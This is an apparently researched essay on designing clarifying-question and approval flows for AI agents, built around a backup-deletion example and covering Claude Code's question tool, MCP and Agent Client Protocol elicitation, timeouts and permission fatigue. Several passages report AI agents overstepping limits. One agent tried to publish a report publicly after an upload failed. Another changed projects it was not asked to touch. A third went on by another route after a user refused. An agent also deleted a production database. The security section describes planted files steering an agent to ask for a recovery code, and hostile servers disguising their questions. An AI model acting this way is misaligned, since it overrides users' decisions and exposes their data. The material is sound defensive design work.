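By reading the plan, a user can catch mistakes that the agent has no doubts about. In one of Mozannar and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a charger for a Surface laptop, and the agent plans to look on Amazon. The request is clear, so the agent has nothing to ask, but a user who knows that only Microsoft's own site sells the official charger can correct the plan. The manager might likewise notice accounts-2023.zip in a list of files that the agent plans to delete, but only if she reads the list and the agent names the files instead of writing "delete old backups".

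Once work has begun, the agent asks far less readily. In a one-paragraph description of the user, the developers told the lead agent to do its best with its other helpers before asking the user for help. This keeps interruptions down, but the agent can delete the wrong files without getting stuck, so it could finish the job without seeing a reason to ask. The paragraph has a large effect on whether the agent asks. Mozannar and colleagues say they arrived at its wording by informally trying out the system, because they had no clear measure of the right time to interrupt.

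Microsoft's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent* explains that users can also control how often the agent needs their approval. *Magentic-UI* has since gained a small virtual machine that isolates the browser from the user's computer, and it still has action guards. The isolation limits some damage even when the developers, the judge and the user all miss a problem.

### Dividing decisions by who knows what

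Often more than one party could have prevented the same accident. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* discusses an agent that makes a mistaken purchase. The company that deployed the agent could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have declined to let it buy anything. Knowing that either could have prevented the mistake doesn't help a developer decide who should handle which decision.

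It is better to assign each decision to whoever has the knowledge it requires. Developers know which hazards recur and can find out which laws apply. The model has access to the particular files and can detect an unusual one. The user knows what she was trying to achieve. Each lacks information that another has. The user, for instance, may not know that her storage system empties its bin every night.

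OpenAI points out that a model rarely knows the user's full situation or what safeguards exist outside the conversation. It may not know whether anyone is there to answer, since a model accessed through OpenAI's API can't tell whether the application has a separate user. A developer can fix much of this in a few sentences by telling the model how long the storage system keeps deleted files, whether a person is watching, and how long that person usually takes to reply. In the earlier calculation, whether asking the manager was better than deleting at once depended only on how long the system keeps deleted files.

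For the backups, the decisions could be divided like this:

| Decision | Who has the knowledge | Who should decide, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent ever delete files permanently? | Developer, from how the storage works | Developer, by limiting the agent's access |
| Must the company keep certain records by law? | Company's lawyers | Company, through a block that the manager can't lift |
| Which actions have to wait for an answer? | Developer, from past accidents | Developer, through a hook |
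| What does "old" mean? | Manager | Manager, when the agent asks |
| Is anything unusual about these files? | Model, after searching the folder | Model, which writes a question about what it found |
| Does accounting still need its archive? | Accounting | Accounting, through the manager or directly |
| How bad is a lost file compared with an interruption? | Company and manager | Developer sets rough figures after asking them |
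| Should the report be a table or a paragraph? | Manager, but little depends on it | Model, which picks one |

The legal row shows why the person giving the instructions can't decide everything. If the law requires the company to keep its accounts for six years, the manager's "yes, delete it" doesn't change that. By asking her, the agent could waste her time or, worse, treat her answer as permission. Blocking the deletion is better because the agent then doesn't need her answer.

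Developers should decide the row about interruptions, even if the model is clever, because a model can't deduce from an office's old files how much the office values them. OpenAI makes a related point when it explains why it writes a *Model Spec*, saying that intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs to make. A more capable model might estimate the chance of a mistake very accurately and still need someone to tell it how bad the mistake would be.

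When people disagree about a decision in the table, a useful rule is that anyone can make the agent more careful, but only the person responsible for a protection can remove it. The manager can add "don't touch anything from this year", and the model can add a question, but neither can remove the developer's hold on permanent deletions. The drawback is that protections, like fixed questions, will accumulate unless someone reviews them.

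### Limits that don't depend on a question

The questions that the table assigns to the model protect the files only if the model asks them, so anything that must never happen has to be blocked by a limit that works even when the model asks nothing.

Training doesn't remove the need for such a limit. OpenAI wants its agents to respect the scope that the user has agreed to, but acknowledges that its models don't yet fully match the *Model Spec*. An agent will leave its scope without asking if it doesn't recognise the boundary or doesn't treat it as binding.

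A limit in ordinary software is more dependable, though some limits block less than they appear to. Anthropic gives the example of a rule that stops Claude from writing to a folder called "secrets". The rule blocks Claude's own file tools and common shell commands, but a script that Claude runs can still open the files itself and write to them. For stronger protection, Anthropic points developers to limits that the operating system enforces.

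In the backup example, the developer could give the agent a storage account that can move files to a recoverable folder but can't permanently delete them. Someone with a different account would empty that folder after a month. Even if the agent misjudged the archive, misread the manager and skipped every question, accounting would have a month to get its file back. Similarly, Grigorev's approval of the wrong command would have mattered less if his agent's credentials hadn't allowed it to destroy a production database.

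These limits prevent the agent from destroying the file by itself, but clarifying questions are still necessary because accounting may not notice that its archive is missing until the month is over.

### Whether to require particular safeguards by law

If hard limits matter this much, governments could require them, or require agents to ask for approval. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic argued against prescribing particular patterns of interaction, because requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It said regulators should instead look at whether people can monitor an agent effectively and step in when needed. Anthropic's usage data give this some support. Experienced Claude Code users let more actions through automatically than new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often, so they seem to be supervising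 differently rather than supervising less.

The evidence in earlier sections also supports Anthropic's position. Users approve the great majority of permission prompts, and Ontario's hospitals reported near-universal use of surgical checklists without a clear fall in deaths. A law requiring a clarifying question before every deletion could easily produce thousands of questions that nobody reads.

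But people can step in only if they have time, and according to the OECD's entry on PocketOS, its database and backups were deleted in nine seconds. Someone watching the screen would hardly have had time to understand the command. For permanent actions, people have to be able to intervene beforehand, and that is already a requirement on how the agent works.

The people who lose the most may also have no say in the design. OpenAI gives developers broad latitude partly because it trusts that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users will lose business. That may be true, but competition also favors agents that interrupt less. The manager who chose the agent likes having fewer interruptions, while the accounting department, which was never a customer, loses its archive. This is the best argument for some kind of legal requirement, since neither the market nor the manager's preferences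 will protect accounting.

A requirement could avoid most of Anthropic's objection by specifying a result instead of how the agent interacts with the user. For example, a law could require that business records deleted by an agent stay recoverable for thirty days. Developers could comply with a storage setting, without asking the user anything, and an inspector could check by deleting a test file and trying to restore it. That wouldn't work for sent emails or bank transfers, which a storage setting can't undo. For those, a law would have to require a delay or an answer from a person before the action, and Anthropic's worry that people approve prompts without reading them would apply again.

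## Building an interface for questions nobody wrote in advance

When the model writes a question about accounts-2023.zip, the host application has to show the question to the manager, collect her answer and pass it back. When the developers wrote the application, they didn't know what the question would be or what kind of answer it would need. An agent might ask for a yes or no, a date, or a choice among 31 files.

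Developers usually solve this by fixing the form of a question and letting the model write its content. They might decide, for example, that every question consists of a sentence and a few options, and then build one screen that displays any question of that form.

### How Anthropic arrived at its question tool

Claude could already ask questions in ordinary text, but Anthropic found that answering them took people longer than it should. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) describes three attempts to speed this up in Claude Code.

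The first attempt extended the existing tool Claude uses to present a finished plan, so that it could also include a list of questions about the plan. This was the easiest change to make, but it confused Claude, which had to commit to a plan while asking questions that could invalidate it. Suppose Claude plans to delete everything older than ninety days and also asks what counts as old. If the manager answers "a year", the plan is wrong, and it was unclear whether Claude should then present a second one.

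In the second attempt, Claude wrote its questions as a bulleted list with the options in brackets, and the software turned the list into a clickable interface. Claude usually kept to the format, but sometimes it added sentences, left out options or abandoned the structure. If the option "I don't know" was missing, the software couldn't determine whether Claude had left it out by mistake or on purpose.

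The third attempt was a separate tool for asking questions. Claude can call it at any point, though its instructions especially encourage using it during planning. The software shows the questions in a dialog box and pauses Claude until the user answers. Claude has to fill in named fields, so the software can check that a question has options before displaying it. Anthropic reports that the tool worked well but gives no figures, and doubts that it has reached its final form.

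### The format of a question

Each of the one to four questions in a call has these fields:

| Field | What it holds | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The full text that the user reads | None stated |
| Header | A short label | 12 characters |
| Options | The choices, each with a label and a description | Two to four |
| Multiple selection | Whether the user may pick more than one option | Yes or no |
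| Preview | A mock-up of what an option would look like | Optional, and only in the TypeScript version of the kit |

Previews are off by default. If the developer turns them on, Claude adds them where a visual comparison helps, such as a choice between two page layouts, and omits them from yes-or-no questions. The manager might find it useful to see her report as a table and as a paragraph, but a preview wouldn't help her decide about the archive.

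### One question from the model to the screen and back

Here is the question about accounting's archive in this format:

```json
{
  "questions": [{
    "question": "I can't find another copy of accounts-2023.zip. If I delete it, nobody can restore it. Does accounting still need it?",
    "header": "2023 archive",
    "options": [
      {"label": "Yes, keep it", "description": "The file stays where it is"},
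      {"label": "No, delete it", "description": "The file is gone for good"},
      {"label": "I don't know", "description": "The file stays for now"}
    ],
    "multiSelect": false
  }]
}
```

It reaches the manager and comes back in six steps:

1. The model calls the question tool with this text instead of proposing a deletion.
2. Anthropic's software pauses the agent and passes the call to a function in the host application. The same function handles approval requests, so it has to check which kind of call it has received.
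3. The host application displays the header, the question and the three options, and adds a fourth choice, "Other", with a text box.
4. The manager picks "Yes, keep it".
5. The function returns the original questions together with a list of answers, which pairs the full text of each question with the label she chose.
6. The model reads her answer and carries on with the same task, leaving the file alone.

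A developer who forgets the check in step 2 will show the manager a request to "allow" a question. If she says yes, the model gets permission to ask but no answer.

The pairing in step 5 can also go wrong if the host application shortens or translates the question for display and then returns that version instead of the original wording. If two questions have identical wording, the second answer overwrites the first. When the user picks several options, Anthropic lets the developer return them as a list or as one comma-separated line. The list is safer because a label may itself contain a comma, as in "Keep it, but compress it".

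Typed answers are even easier to misread. The sample program in one edition of Anthropic's guide numbers the options and lets the user type either a number or her own words. Suppose it asks about the cutoff and offers six months, three months and one month, in that order. The manager types "3", meaning three months. The program records the third option, one month, so the agent also deletes the backups between one and three months old, which she wanted to keep. In the TypeScript version, typing "3 months" has the same result, because the function that reads the number ignores the words after it. If she presses Enter by accident, the program returns an empty answer. The program is only a demonstration, but people copy demonstrations. Labelling the options with letters would prevent the first two mistakes, and refusing blank answers would prevent the third.

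Real users have reported similar accidents. In a Hacker News discussion that included Thariq Shihipar, who maintains the question tool at Anthropic, several people complained that Claude Code had treated a mouse click as a choice when they had clicked only to bring the window to the front. Another user said the dialog hid the text that its questions referred to. Nobody in the thread verified these reports, but a developer can guard against both problems by adding a separate "Send" button and having the model write questions that make sense on their own.

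### What the limits cost

Four short options fit on a phone and take seconds to read, but some questions need more. To have the manager tick which of the 31 files to keep, the agent needs eight questions in two calls, because a question can list at most four files and a call at most sixteen. A developer who expects many such questions should build a separate tool that shows all the files in one scrolling list.

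The minimum of two options also has a drawback. An agent that needs to know what a folder is for has to invent two possible answers before it can ask. The manager may pick the closer one even if neither is right.

She therefore needs a way to answer in her own words. Accounting might need the archive until the March audit and want it deleted afterward, which none of the three options covers. Suppose the model's options leave out the right answer one time in ten, and without a text box the manager then picks a harmful option one time in five. The chance of losing the file this way is 2%. With the earlier loss of 1,000, leaving out the text box adds an expected loss of 20, four times the loss from asking the question.

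Anthropic leaves the text box to the host application. The application must return what the manager typed, because if it returned "Other", the model would learn only that its options were wrong. She might also reply with something that makes all the questions pointless, such as "Stop, I meant the backups on the old laptop". Anthropic has a separate field for such a reply, and the model receives her words instead of the list of answers. Without that field, a developer would have to enter her reply as the answer to one question, and the model might treat the others as still open.

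### Questions from outside tools

Sometimes an outside service needs the missing information. The firm that stores the office's backups might offer a delete tool through the Model Context Protocol. The firm then runs what the protocol calls a server, and the host application acts as its client. The server may have a record that accounts-2023.zip is the last copy, information the model lacks. Elicitation lets the server send the manager a question through the host application.

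The storage firm's developers probably wrote the wording, perhaps with a blank for the file name. But the host application's developers have never seen it, so they have the same problem displaying it as they do with a question from the model.

The 28 July 2026 revision of Model Context Protocol again limits what a form can contain. The server sends a message and a description of the fields to fill in. Each field can hold text, a number, a yes or no, or one or more choices from a list. The server can require text to be an email address, a web address, a date, or a date with a time. No field can contain other fields. The protocol's designers deliberately left out more complex structures so that any host application can display any form.

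A flat form can't hold a list of files that each have their own deletion date, unless the server makes every date a separate field. But the form works better than Anthropic's question tool for the manager's cutoff, because the server can request a date directly and the host application can check that she entered one.

Servers may also suggest default values, and the protocol recommends that host applications fill them in. This is convenient when someone is choosing a report format, but dangerous when they are deciding whether to delete a file. If "Delete permanently" is already ticked, the manager can agree to it by pressing "Submit" without reading. The server's developers should make keeping the file the default, or set no default.

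Servers must not use forms to ask for passwords, access keys or payment details. They have to send the user to a web page to enter these, so that the secrets never pass through the host application or the model's context.

The host application returns one of three responses:

- **Accept:** the user filled in the form and sent it, or agreed to open the web page.
- **Decline:** the user explicitly refused.
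- **Cancel:** the user closed the dialog without choosing, or the page failed to load.

The difference matters because a server may offer an alternative after a refusal but ask again later after a dismissal. An interface can easily blur it. The protocol's documentation gives a click on "No" as an example of declining. If the form asks "Does accounting still need this file?" and has a "No" button at the bottom, the manager may click it to say that accounting doesn't need the file, but the server receives only a refusal to answer. Labelling the button "Don't answer" avoids the confusion, and the form itself should include "no" as an answer to the question.

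### Why servers now return a question instead of calling back

Before the July revision, a server that needed an answer called back to the host application in the middle of the job. The original request stayed active until the answer came, as Körbächer (2026) explains in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*. This was awkward for large services, which run many copies of a server and send each request to whichever is free. The manager's answer had to reach the copy that had sent the question, or all the copies needed a shared record of open questions. Roth and McCaffrey (2026), in *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, proposed the new method mainly to make servers cheaper to run.

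With the new method, a deletion goes like this:

1. The host application asks the server to delete 31 files.
2. The server finds that one of them is the last copy. It deletes nothing and returns a result marked "input_required", with its question and a note to itself called the request state. That ends the first request.
3. The host application shows the manager the question and collects her answer.
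4. It sends the deletion request again, with her answer and the unchanged request state.
5. Any copy of the server can read these and finish the job, or return another question.

This technical change affects safety. The release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) quotes Inian Parameshwaran of Supabase, a database company. He says that Supabase had wanted to support elicitation for some time but couldn't do it easily, because its server keeps no record between requests. With the new method, its tools can check with the user before running a query that would delete data.

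The server should ask its question before it changes anything, because the host application repeats the whole request. If the server deletes 30 files and then asks about the 31st, it will get a second request to delete all 31.

The request state needs protection too. The host application holds it while waiting for the manager's answer, and a dishonest one could swap in a different file name. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* requires servers to detect such tampering wherever it could affect what they do or allow. It also recommends tying the state to one user and one request, with a short expiry time. But if the state expires after ten minutes, the manager's Monday reply to a Friday question comes too late, and the server has to ask again. Asking again is annoying but fairly safe, because the folder may have changed over the weekend. Until the state expires, someone could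 also send the same request twice. If accounting uploads a corrected accounts-2023.zip in those ten minutes, the old permission could delete the new file, unless the server keeps its own record that the permission has been used.

The server also can't verify that a person answered. According to Model Context Protocol's reference for Python developers, a client that is itself an agent may generate the answer instead of asking the user. If a storage firm needs the manager herself to agree to a permanent deletion, it could send her to a page on its site where she has to log in. Her agreement there is better evidence than a form, provided the agent can't use her login.

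### The Agent Client Protocol

The Agent Client Protocol (2026) is a standard for connecting agents to the programs people use them in, such as code editors. Its own version of elicitation became stable on 24 July 2026. Until then, an agent could rely on settings chosen at the start of a session or write its questions as ordinary text. Neither gave it a standard way to raise a decision that nobody had anticipated, as the protocol's design document points out.

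The Agent Client Protocol takes its forms and the three responses from the Model Context Protocol, but the agent sends its question directly over a connection that stays open. The agent can then wait or do other work until the answer arrives. The protocol is also more explicit about secrets: if the user's program can't open web pages, it forbids the agent from asking for a password in a form instead. The agent has to find another safe method or abandon the operation.

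| | Anthropic's question tool | Model Context Protocol | Agent Client Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | The model | The server behind an outside tool | The agent |
| What the user sees | One to four questions with two to four options each | A form with simple fields, or a web page | A form with simple fields, or a web page |
| How the question travels | A tool call that pauses the agent | A result that ends the request, which the client then repeats | A direct request over an open connection |
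| Where free text goes | A box that the host application adds | A text field, if the server includes one | A text field, if the agent includes one |

An agent may need both protocols at once, when a storage server sends a question and the agent passes it on to the manager's editor. Developers have to translate between them carefully, because a client that declares elicitation without naming a mode supports forms in the Model Context Protocol but supports no mode in the Agent Client Protocol. If the agent copies such a declaration from the editor to the server unchanged, it will invite forms that the editor can't display.

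### Waiting and resuming

The manager may be in a meeting or on holiday when a question arrives, so the host application has to notify her. Anthropic's kit lets developers run their own code when the agent needs input, and that code can send her an email or a message on her phone.

*Claude Code Tool Result Missing?*, a guide from the software vendor Aident, describes how to shut the agent down during a long wait and resume it later. A hook returns the decision "defer", and the program exits with a session ID and the pending question. The host application saves both, gets an answer by any means, and resumes the session. Aident advises developers to use this only if they have built and tested the whole sequence.

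The host application should also save the facts the question depended on, such as the file's size and date and the number of copies. Before resuming on Monday, it can check whether they are still true. If accounting saved a new version on Saturday, the manager's answer was about the old one, and the agent should ask again.

Anthropic's question tool stops the whole agent, so a badly timed question can waste a night. One user in the Hacker News discussion had several times left Claude working on a project that should have taken hours, only to find later that it had stopped early on to ask a question. In mid-2026, Anthropic tried to fix this by making the dialog continue automatically when nobody answered. Users objected, and Anthropic made waiting the default again in version 2.1.200 of Claude Code. *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* (Tsukuboshi, 2026)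 describes the setting that remains for people who want a time limit. A June 2026 forum post, *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior and leaves the chat in a broken state*, reports the same problem with timeouts in Cursor, a rival coding tool.

Thariq Shihipar apologised for the change, which he had made because questions were blocking long jobs. He said he hadn't really intended the question tool as a safety gate, though some users had come to rely on it as one. An update can change what the dialog does when nobody answers, which is another reason to block permanent deletions with a hook. In their own interfaces, developers can set time limits according to the stakes. For example, a question about the report format can expire after a minute, but the agent should never delete the archive because a question about it went unanswered.

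Subagents can't ask questions themselves, but developers can tell each one to list its unanswered questions in its report. The main agent can then ask them and start a new subagent with the answers. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* says that hooks also run inside subagents and can identify which one made a call. Developers can therefore have the hook that blocks a permanent deletion return a message telling the subagent to leave the file alone and report it.

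### Security

Several programs may put questions on the manager's screen, including the agent, the storage firm's server and a calendar service. The Model Context Protocol requires the host application to make clear which server sent a question. The application should take the server's name from its own list of connections and show it in a part of the screen where servers can't write. Otherwise a hostile server could disguise its question by starting it with "Message from the IT department". When the agent relays a server's question, the screen may show only the agent's name, so the agent should say which server sent it.

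Both protocols forbid asking for passwords in a form, but a hostile server will ignore the rule. The host application can't reliably enforce it, because a field labelled "Access phrase" looks like any other text field. It can show a warning beside every text box and block forms that use obvious words such as "password", but some requests for passwords will still get through. Anthropic's question tool has the same problem, and anything the manager types there goes straight into the model's context.

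Web pages that collect secrets carry risks. The host application must show the full address and get the user's consent before opening the page, and must not load it in advance. It should also warn about addresses that use look-alike letters from other alphabets. Attackers can misuse even a legitimate page. An attacker with an account at the same storage firm could start to connect an outside service, receive a link and send it to the manager. If she follows the link and approves the connection, the firm may give the attacker's account her access to that service. To prevent this, the server has to check that the person who opens the page is the one who started the process.

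The host application also has to treat the content of a question as untrusted. If developers allow HTML previews, Anthropic's kit rejects any that contain script tags, style tags or a document declaration. But an attribute on an ordinary image tag can also run code, and an image loaded from another site could leak private data in its address. Developers should remove everything except a short list of harmless tags, or use plain-text previews. The first version of the Agent Client Protocol also lets an agent supply a pattern that the user's answer must match, and some patterns take so long to check that they freeze the screen. The protocol requires a limit on checking time, and its second version drops patterns.

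Cleaning the markup doesn't help if the attack is in the words themselves. A file planted in the backup folder could mislead the agent about the archive, or get it to ask the manager for her recovery code. Either way, the question would look normal. The host application can limit the damage by showing facts it has looked up itself, such as "Copies found: 1", next to the model's wording. It should also leave web addresses in a question unclickable, as both protocols advise.

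The interface also shouldn't treat the answer as permission to run a command. A manipulated model could offer an option labelled "Tidy up safely" and follow it with a permanent deletion. The manager would have agreed to the label without seeing the command. If the deletion still has to pass the developer's own check, her click does no harm by itself.

### Checks for a builder

A builder can run these checks with a folder of worthless files:

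1. Limit the agent to reading files and give it an ambiguous request. A question should still reach the screen.
2. Offer six months, three months and one month, and type "3 months". The recorded answer should be three months.
3. Press Enter without typing anything, then click on the window's edge. Neither should count as an answer.
4. Send two questions with the same wording, and an option whose label contains a comma. Each answer should come back whole and attached to the right question.
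5. Open a question with a long file name and three sentences of explanation on a small phone. All of it should be readable before the user can send an answer.
6. Answer "no", then decline to answer, then close the dialog. The log should show three different results.
7. Ask a question, shut the process down overnight and change the file. When the answer arrives, the agent should notice the change and ask again.
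8. Leave a question about a deletion open past every time limit in the system. The file should still be there.
9. Send the same approved deletion twice. The server should reject the second request.
10. Have a subagent try to delete the last copy of a file. The hook should stop it, and the main agent should ask about the file.
11. Put an image from another site and a piece of code into a preview. The screen should load neither.
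12. Plant a file that tells the agent to ask for a password. If the question appears at all, it should carry a warning and the name of whoever is asking.
13. Look for every question and answer in the log. In *Cursor CLI AskQuestion tool skips preToolUse and postToolUse hooks*, a user reports a session from May 2026 in which shell commands triggered the hooks and the question didn't, so any check or record that depended on them would have missed it.

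## Acting on an answer, a refusal or silence

Once the host application passes on the manager's reply, the agent has to work out what the reply allows it to do. Most replies let it continue with part of the job. Only a clear answer about accounting's archive can justify deleting it.

### Answers

Suppose the agent asks what counts as old and the manager picks "older than a year". The agent can use that cutoff without asking her to confirm it. It should then redo its list of 31 files to delete, because it based that list on its own guess of ninety days. It still can't delete accounts-2023.zip, even though the file is older than a year, because the manager was answering a question about age and may not know that there is no other copy.

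An answer can also contradict the instructions. Say the manager began by telling the agent not to touch anything from this year, and in October she answers that "old" means older than three months. Her answer would let the agent delete a backup from May, but her earlier instruction forbids it. She may have changed her mind or forgotten the limit she set an hour earlier. The agent should show her both statements and ask which applies. In the meantime, it can delete backups from earlier years, which both statements allow. If her answer conflicts with a rule she can't change, such as a legal duty to keep accounts, the agent should follow the rule and tell her so.

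If the manager says "I don't know", the agent should leave the archive alone, ask her who would know, and finish whatever doesn't depend on the answer. Rephrasing the question won't help. Developers have to put this in the agent's instructions. The sample program in Anthropic's guide accepts a typed "i don't know" and passes it to the model like any other answer, so the model decides what to do next.

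When the user answers "use your judgment", she lets the agent choose but gives it no new facts. The agent can pick a cutoff or a report format and tell her what it picked. It still doesn't know whether accounting needs the archive, so a permanent deletion is as risky as before. The agent should therefore read the phrase as permission to choose only among reversible steps.

### Refusals

The manager may decline to answer because the question seems irrelevant or the information is confidential. The agent shouldn't press her. It can treat the fact as unknown, keep the file, and list the file as unresolved in its report.

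A refusal to allow an action is harder to interpret. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether Codex was still respecting the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users say whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach. For example, a user might forbid an agent only from opening a password file, or from doing anything that requires the password.

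Looking for another route is often the right response. In OpenAI's illustrative figures, an automated reviewer rejects seven of Codex's actions, and Codex finds a safer alternative in four cases and stops to ask the user in three. But the alternative can be worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked the attempt.

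When a person refuses an action, the agent should not produce the same result another way. If the manager refuses to let the agent delete the archive, it may free space by removing duplicates of other files. It may not overwrite the archive or move it to a folder that empties automatically, because she would still lose the file. Two buttons, "Keep this file" and "Don't delete anything", would let her specify what she is refusing.

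Developers should also limit how many alternatives an agent can try. In Claude Code's auto mode, an automated check reviews actions in place of the user. If the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### When no answer comes

If the manager closes the dialog without choosing, she may have closed it by mistake, so the agent can ask again when it reports on the rest of the job. If she closes it again, the agent should stop interrupting her and treat the question as unanswered.

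With an unanswered question, the agent can stop, take only reversible steps, or continue on a stated assumption. Suppose it asks about the cutoff at 5 p.m. on Friday and the manager returns at 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours later. If each hour of delay costs 1, the earlier figures give these expected losses:

| Option | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Stop until Monday, with a 2% chance that her answer is wrong | 64 + 0.02 × 1,000 = **84** |
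| Move the files to a recoverable folder | 8 + 0.10 × 20 = **10** |
| Delete on the assumption that "old" means ninety days | 0.10 × 1,000 = **100** |

Moving the files is best, as long as the agent waits for her answer before emptying the folder. If it can't move them, stopping is better than deleting unless the loss from an hour's delay exceeds 1.25. Stating an assumption is still fine for the report format, but it doesn't make a permanent deletion safer.

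Some products have handled silence badly. nocode.tech reports that Claude Code's automatic continuation, which Anthropic has since turned off by default, stopped waiting for an answer after 60 seconds and told the model to "Proceed using your best judgment based on the context so far." It showed a countdown only in the last 20 seconds. If someone had answered part of a set of questions and stepped away, the software submitted the incomplete answers. *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026) reports that three times in one day, its writer stopped to think about a question and found that the agent had already picked an answer and started work.

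In these cases the model received much the same message as if a manager had told it to use its judgment, although nobody had. Tsukuboshi notes that for users who still set a time limit, the software takes whichever option is selected when the limit expires. If the manager leaves her desk with "Delete it" selected and the limit expires, the software treats her absence as a yes. Mercer (2026) writes in *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* that Codex can also attach a time limit to a question, after which the host application may resolve it without the user.

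Users of Cursor have reported related faults. *AskQuestion tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay* describes an agent that received the same text after a timeout as after a deliberate skip, so it couldn't tell whether the user was away or had declined to answer. In *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, the timeout erased an answer while the user was typing it, and the model ignored answers that arrived late. When nobody has answered, a host application should send the agent a different message from the one for a skip, such as "No answer yet; nobody has approved anything". It should also accept a late answer whenever the agent can still use it.

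### How far an answer reaches

"Yes, older than a year" settles the cutoff for these backups. It doesn't permit the agent to delete year-old files from the contracts folder, or to return next month and delete the backups that have turned a year old since then. The manager may have chosen a year because an audit had just ended, and another may have begun by next month.

Access to a folder isn't permission to change everything in it, either. An interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent changed others too.

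An agent that forgets everything will ask the manager the same questions every month, so it should remember some answers. Which ones depends on how long the answer is likely to stay true and what happens if it no longer is:

| Answer | How long to remember it |
|---|---|
| "Send the report as a table" | Until she changes it |
| "Old means older than a year" | As a suggestion for the same folder, which she can see and change next time |
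| "Accounting doesn't need the 2023 archive" | For this version of this file, until the job ends |
| "Yes, delete it" | Only until the agent has deleted the file |

The agent should store each answer with the question, the date, the folder and the name of the person who answered. Without the question, the agent could later treat a saved "yes" as permission for almost anything.

Permission rules need more care, because users tend to make them too broad. Anthropic's kit lets a user who approves a command save a rule so that matching commands run without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule allowing some kind of shell command. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which can do almost anything, including delete files. Auto mode now ignores such broad rules.

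Software shouldn't infer a rule from repeated approvals either. Salerno and colleagues found that people approve familiar requests out of habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. If the manager has approved ten deletions in a row, she may have stopped reading the requests.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people supervise an agent better if they set rules in advance. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, and another saw only the actions a model had flagged. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

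Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. They then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, the rules group blocked 40% of unrequested actions, compared with 60% for people who reviewed everything and 54% for those who saw only flagged actions. The difference between 40% and 54% could be due to chance. Yan also added participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended, and nobody risked losing real files. Still, a developer who asks the manager for a standing rule about deletions should expect her to choose "ask me", and shouldn't assume that she will then read each request carefully.

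### Answers given without reading

An experiment by Anthropic shows how little people read permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic published the result to support a change to its own product. But the result is consistent with Salerno and colleagues' survey, in which 33.6% of respondents admitted they had become less careful over time.

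A click on "approve" is therefore weak evidence that a command is safe. Suppose 5% of the commands an agent submits are dangerous. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of all permission prompts. If they approve that share of safe commands and, like the testers, 86.4% of dangerous ones, the dangerous share of the approved commands is

0.05 × 0.864 / (0.05 × 0.864 + 0.95 × 0.97) ≈ 4.5%

Human approval reduced the risk from 5% to 4.5%. After 50 prompts, when testers approved about 95% of dangerous commands, the risk was 4.9%.

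The harm also shows up in accident reports. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had played a part in 105. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent act without prompts, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what the command would do to the files.

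Clarifying questions may get more attention than permission requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of its permission requests. People may read plans more carefully, or the plans may be wrong more often. A question about accounting's archive will probably get a better answer if the agent hasn't already asked fifty times for permission to list a folder.

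Automated review can remove many of those requests. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, but those commands were recognisably dangerous. Deleting an old archive looks routine, and checking the command can't show whether accounting still needs the file. Developers can let software block recognisably dangerous commands and save the manager's attention for questions that only she or her colleagues can answer.

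### How the options can steer the answer

A model that writes both the question and the options can inadvertently steer the manager's choice. Suppose its plan already uses a 90-day cutoff. It might offer "Older than 90 days (recommended)", "Older than 60 days" and "Older than 30 days". All three would delete accounts-2023.zip, so the manager can choose a cutoff but has no option that keeps the file.

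The first or recommended option is the easiest to accept, especially if the manager assumes that the agent has checked it. But "recommended" may mean only that the option fits the agent's existing plan.

Yan's experiment gives indirect evidence that the same request can get different answers in different settings. All three groups saw the same description of a request to permanently delete an old work timesheet. Of the people who reviewed every action, 35% approved it, compared with 59% of those in the rules group who were asked. If everyone else in the rules group had refused, that group's approval rate would still have been 49%. With about 35 people in each group, a difference on one request could be chance, but the rules group had the highest approval rate for all seven unrequested actions. Yan didn't vary the order of options or recommend any of them, so the experiment doesn't measure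 how much order or recommendations affect answers.

People may also answer confidently without knowing. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 73.0% said they fully understood their agents' behaviour, while 62.6% doubted whether agents did what they claimed, so at least 35.6% said both. Similarly, the manager may click "No, delete it" because accounting has never mentioned the archive to her. Before a permanent deletion, the agent can ask how she knows, with options such as "Accounting told me" and "I'm assuming so". If she is assuming, the agent should keep the file.

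Neutral wording, a statement of what each choice will do, and an option to do nothing all help, but each has limits:

- **Neutral wording** can't supply an answer that the model didn't think of, so the manager still needs a text box.
- **Stated consequences** come from the model and may be wrong, which is another reason for the host application to show facts it has looked up itself.
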